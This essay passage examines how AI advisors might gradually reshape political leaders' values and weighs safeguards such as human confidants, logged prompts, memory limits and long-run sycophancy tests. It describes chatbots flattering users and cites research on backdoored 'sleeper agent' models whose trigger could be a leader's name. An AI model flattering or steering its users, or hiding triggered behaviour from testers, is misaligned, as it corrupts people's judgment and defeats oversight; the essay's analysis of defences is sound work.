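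A year later, in *Risks from AI Persuasion*, Beth Barnes added that a system talking to huge numbers of people gives its developer rapid evidence of what persuades them, which few human persuaders have ever had. She was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate danger or as one example of the general difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. Experiments have since borne out the expectation that AI would become very persuasive, but they did not measure deep values.

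### Obstacles to a leader's conversion

Leaders have protections that Moon's followers lacked. A prime minister has staff whose job is to find fault with her plans, and rivals who want to. In South Korea, opposition politicians challenged Lee's Gemini answer within two days by putting their own questions to the same chatbot. But they could do this only because he had chosen to publish the answer. Staff are also a weaker check if they use the same AI system as the leader to write their memos, because advice that seems to agree independently may all come from one model.

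Elections can remove a leader whose aims have changed, and they can also give investigators access to her records. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. They will gain it about 13 months after Trump's reported conversation with Grok and a year after the operation in Venezuela. This check doesn't apply to generals, who are not elected, or to most chief executives, who answer only to a board.

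Powerful people tend to discount advice, which should protect them from the influence of AI systems as well as ministers, but Trump's reported opinion of Grok suggests how this protection can fail. One successful prediction seems to have impressed him, although many people who followed Venezuela could have told him that Maduro was unpopular. A leader impressed by a system's predictions might then listen to its views on what is worth wanting.

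Competition between AI companies also helps, because a leader who dislikes or distrusts one model can try another. But she may choose the one that flatters her, as a small majority of participants did in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison.

Together, these obstacles make a sudden or public conversion unlikely. They protect less against a slow, private change, because rivals and voters can respond only to what they see a leader do.

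### Safeguards and what they cost

The secretary-general of the UAE cabinet said in January 2026 that AI may inform decisions but that authority must stay human, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Many governments and companies give similar assurances. But AI can also sway human judgment, as The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* observes. Requiring a person to make the final decision offers no protection if the system has changed what that person wants. Safeguards therefore have to address the conditions before the decision.

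A leader's best protection against a one-sided bond with an AI advisor is probably having other people to talk to. In a 2025 experiment, José Parra-Moyano and colleagues had more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Half then discussed their forecasts with peers, and half consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse. The experiment covered only one share price, but it suggests colleagues can restrain a leader in ways a chatbot may not.

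A confidant can also leak secrets or seek favours, and Park's trouble came from a human friend. A retired politician with no further ambitions, perhaps from another party, would be safer than an aide who hopes for promotion. The leader also has to keep her appointments with the confidant when she is busy, which is when she is most likely to turn to her phone.

**Several advisors.** Consulting two chatbots, as Kristersson did, gives less protection than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Leading models also all tend to flatter users. A human expert who has not used the same models is a more independent check, but costs more and takes longer. Neither kind of advisor helps much if the leader collects several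 opinions and keeps the one she likes.

**Checks on summaries.** An official could compare a random tenth of the advisor's summaries with the original papers and report any objection they left out. In the British water review, the AI tool Consult took about two hours and cost £240, but experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. A government in a hurry will be tempted to skip such checks.

Privacy from staff is easier to reduce than the other features, because the system can log every exchange for others to read. The US National Archives has told agencies to keep as records any AI prompts and results they rely on in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Raskin and Garcia, two congressmen who signed a letter to Trump about his AI use, argue that presidential records law already covers his prompts. A White House official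 has said that the administration preserves everything the law requires.

Kyle's case shows that such records can reach the public, but disclosure may also lead leaders to have these conversations elsewhere. Tech.eu reports that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, don't use chatbots for ministerial business, though both use AI outside work. Nobody has shown that Kyle's experience was the reason. A leader who expects journalists to read her questions about tax is unlikely to type her doubts about her marriage into the same account, and a bond is more likely to form in conversations about such doubts. A complete log would also be valuable to foreign spies. One compromise would be a sealed record that a small independent panel could read after a delay, although the leader might already have acted by then.

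For a 2025 study, Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how models replied with and without that background. Models tended to agree with users more when they had this background, and the largest increases came from stored profiles of the user. A government could let an AI advisor remember policies but erase its memory of the leader's character and family every month. The advisor would become less helpful on personal matters, and the leader would lose a record that might have shown her how much her values had changed.

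**Tests over long use.** Most tests of sycophancy look at a single reply, so they would miss a change that took a year. Testers could replay a leader's past conversations to each new version of the advisor, or ask it the same question from opposite sides. They would need access to the leader's confidential conversations and would have to repeat the tests after every update. A model that someone had deliberately steered could still pass. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, found that models trained to misbehave only when they saw a particular trigger kept doing so after standard safety training. If the trigger were a prime minister's name, testers who left it out of their prompts would find nothing wrong.

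All of these measures monitor the advisor or the leader's contacts. An easier one would track her values directly. On taking office, she could write down what she would refuse to give up, and in exchange for what, then seal the answers and answer the same questions every year. An old friend could then compare them. A difference would prove nothing by itself, since she might have changed her mind for good reasons, but it would give the friend a reason to ask her about it.
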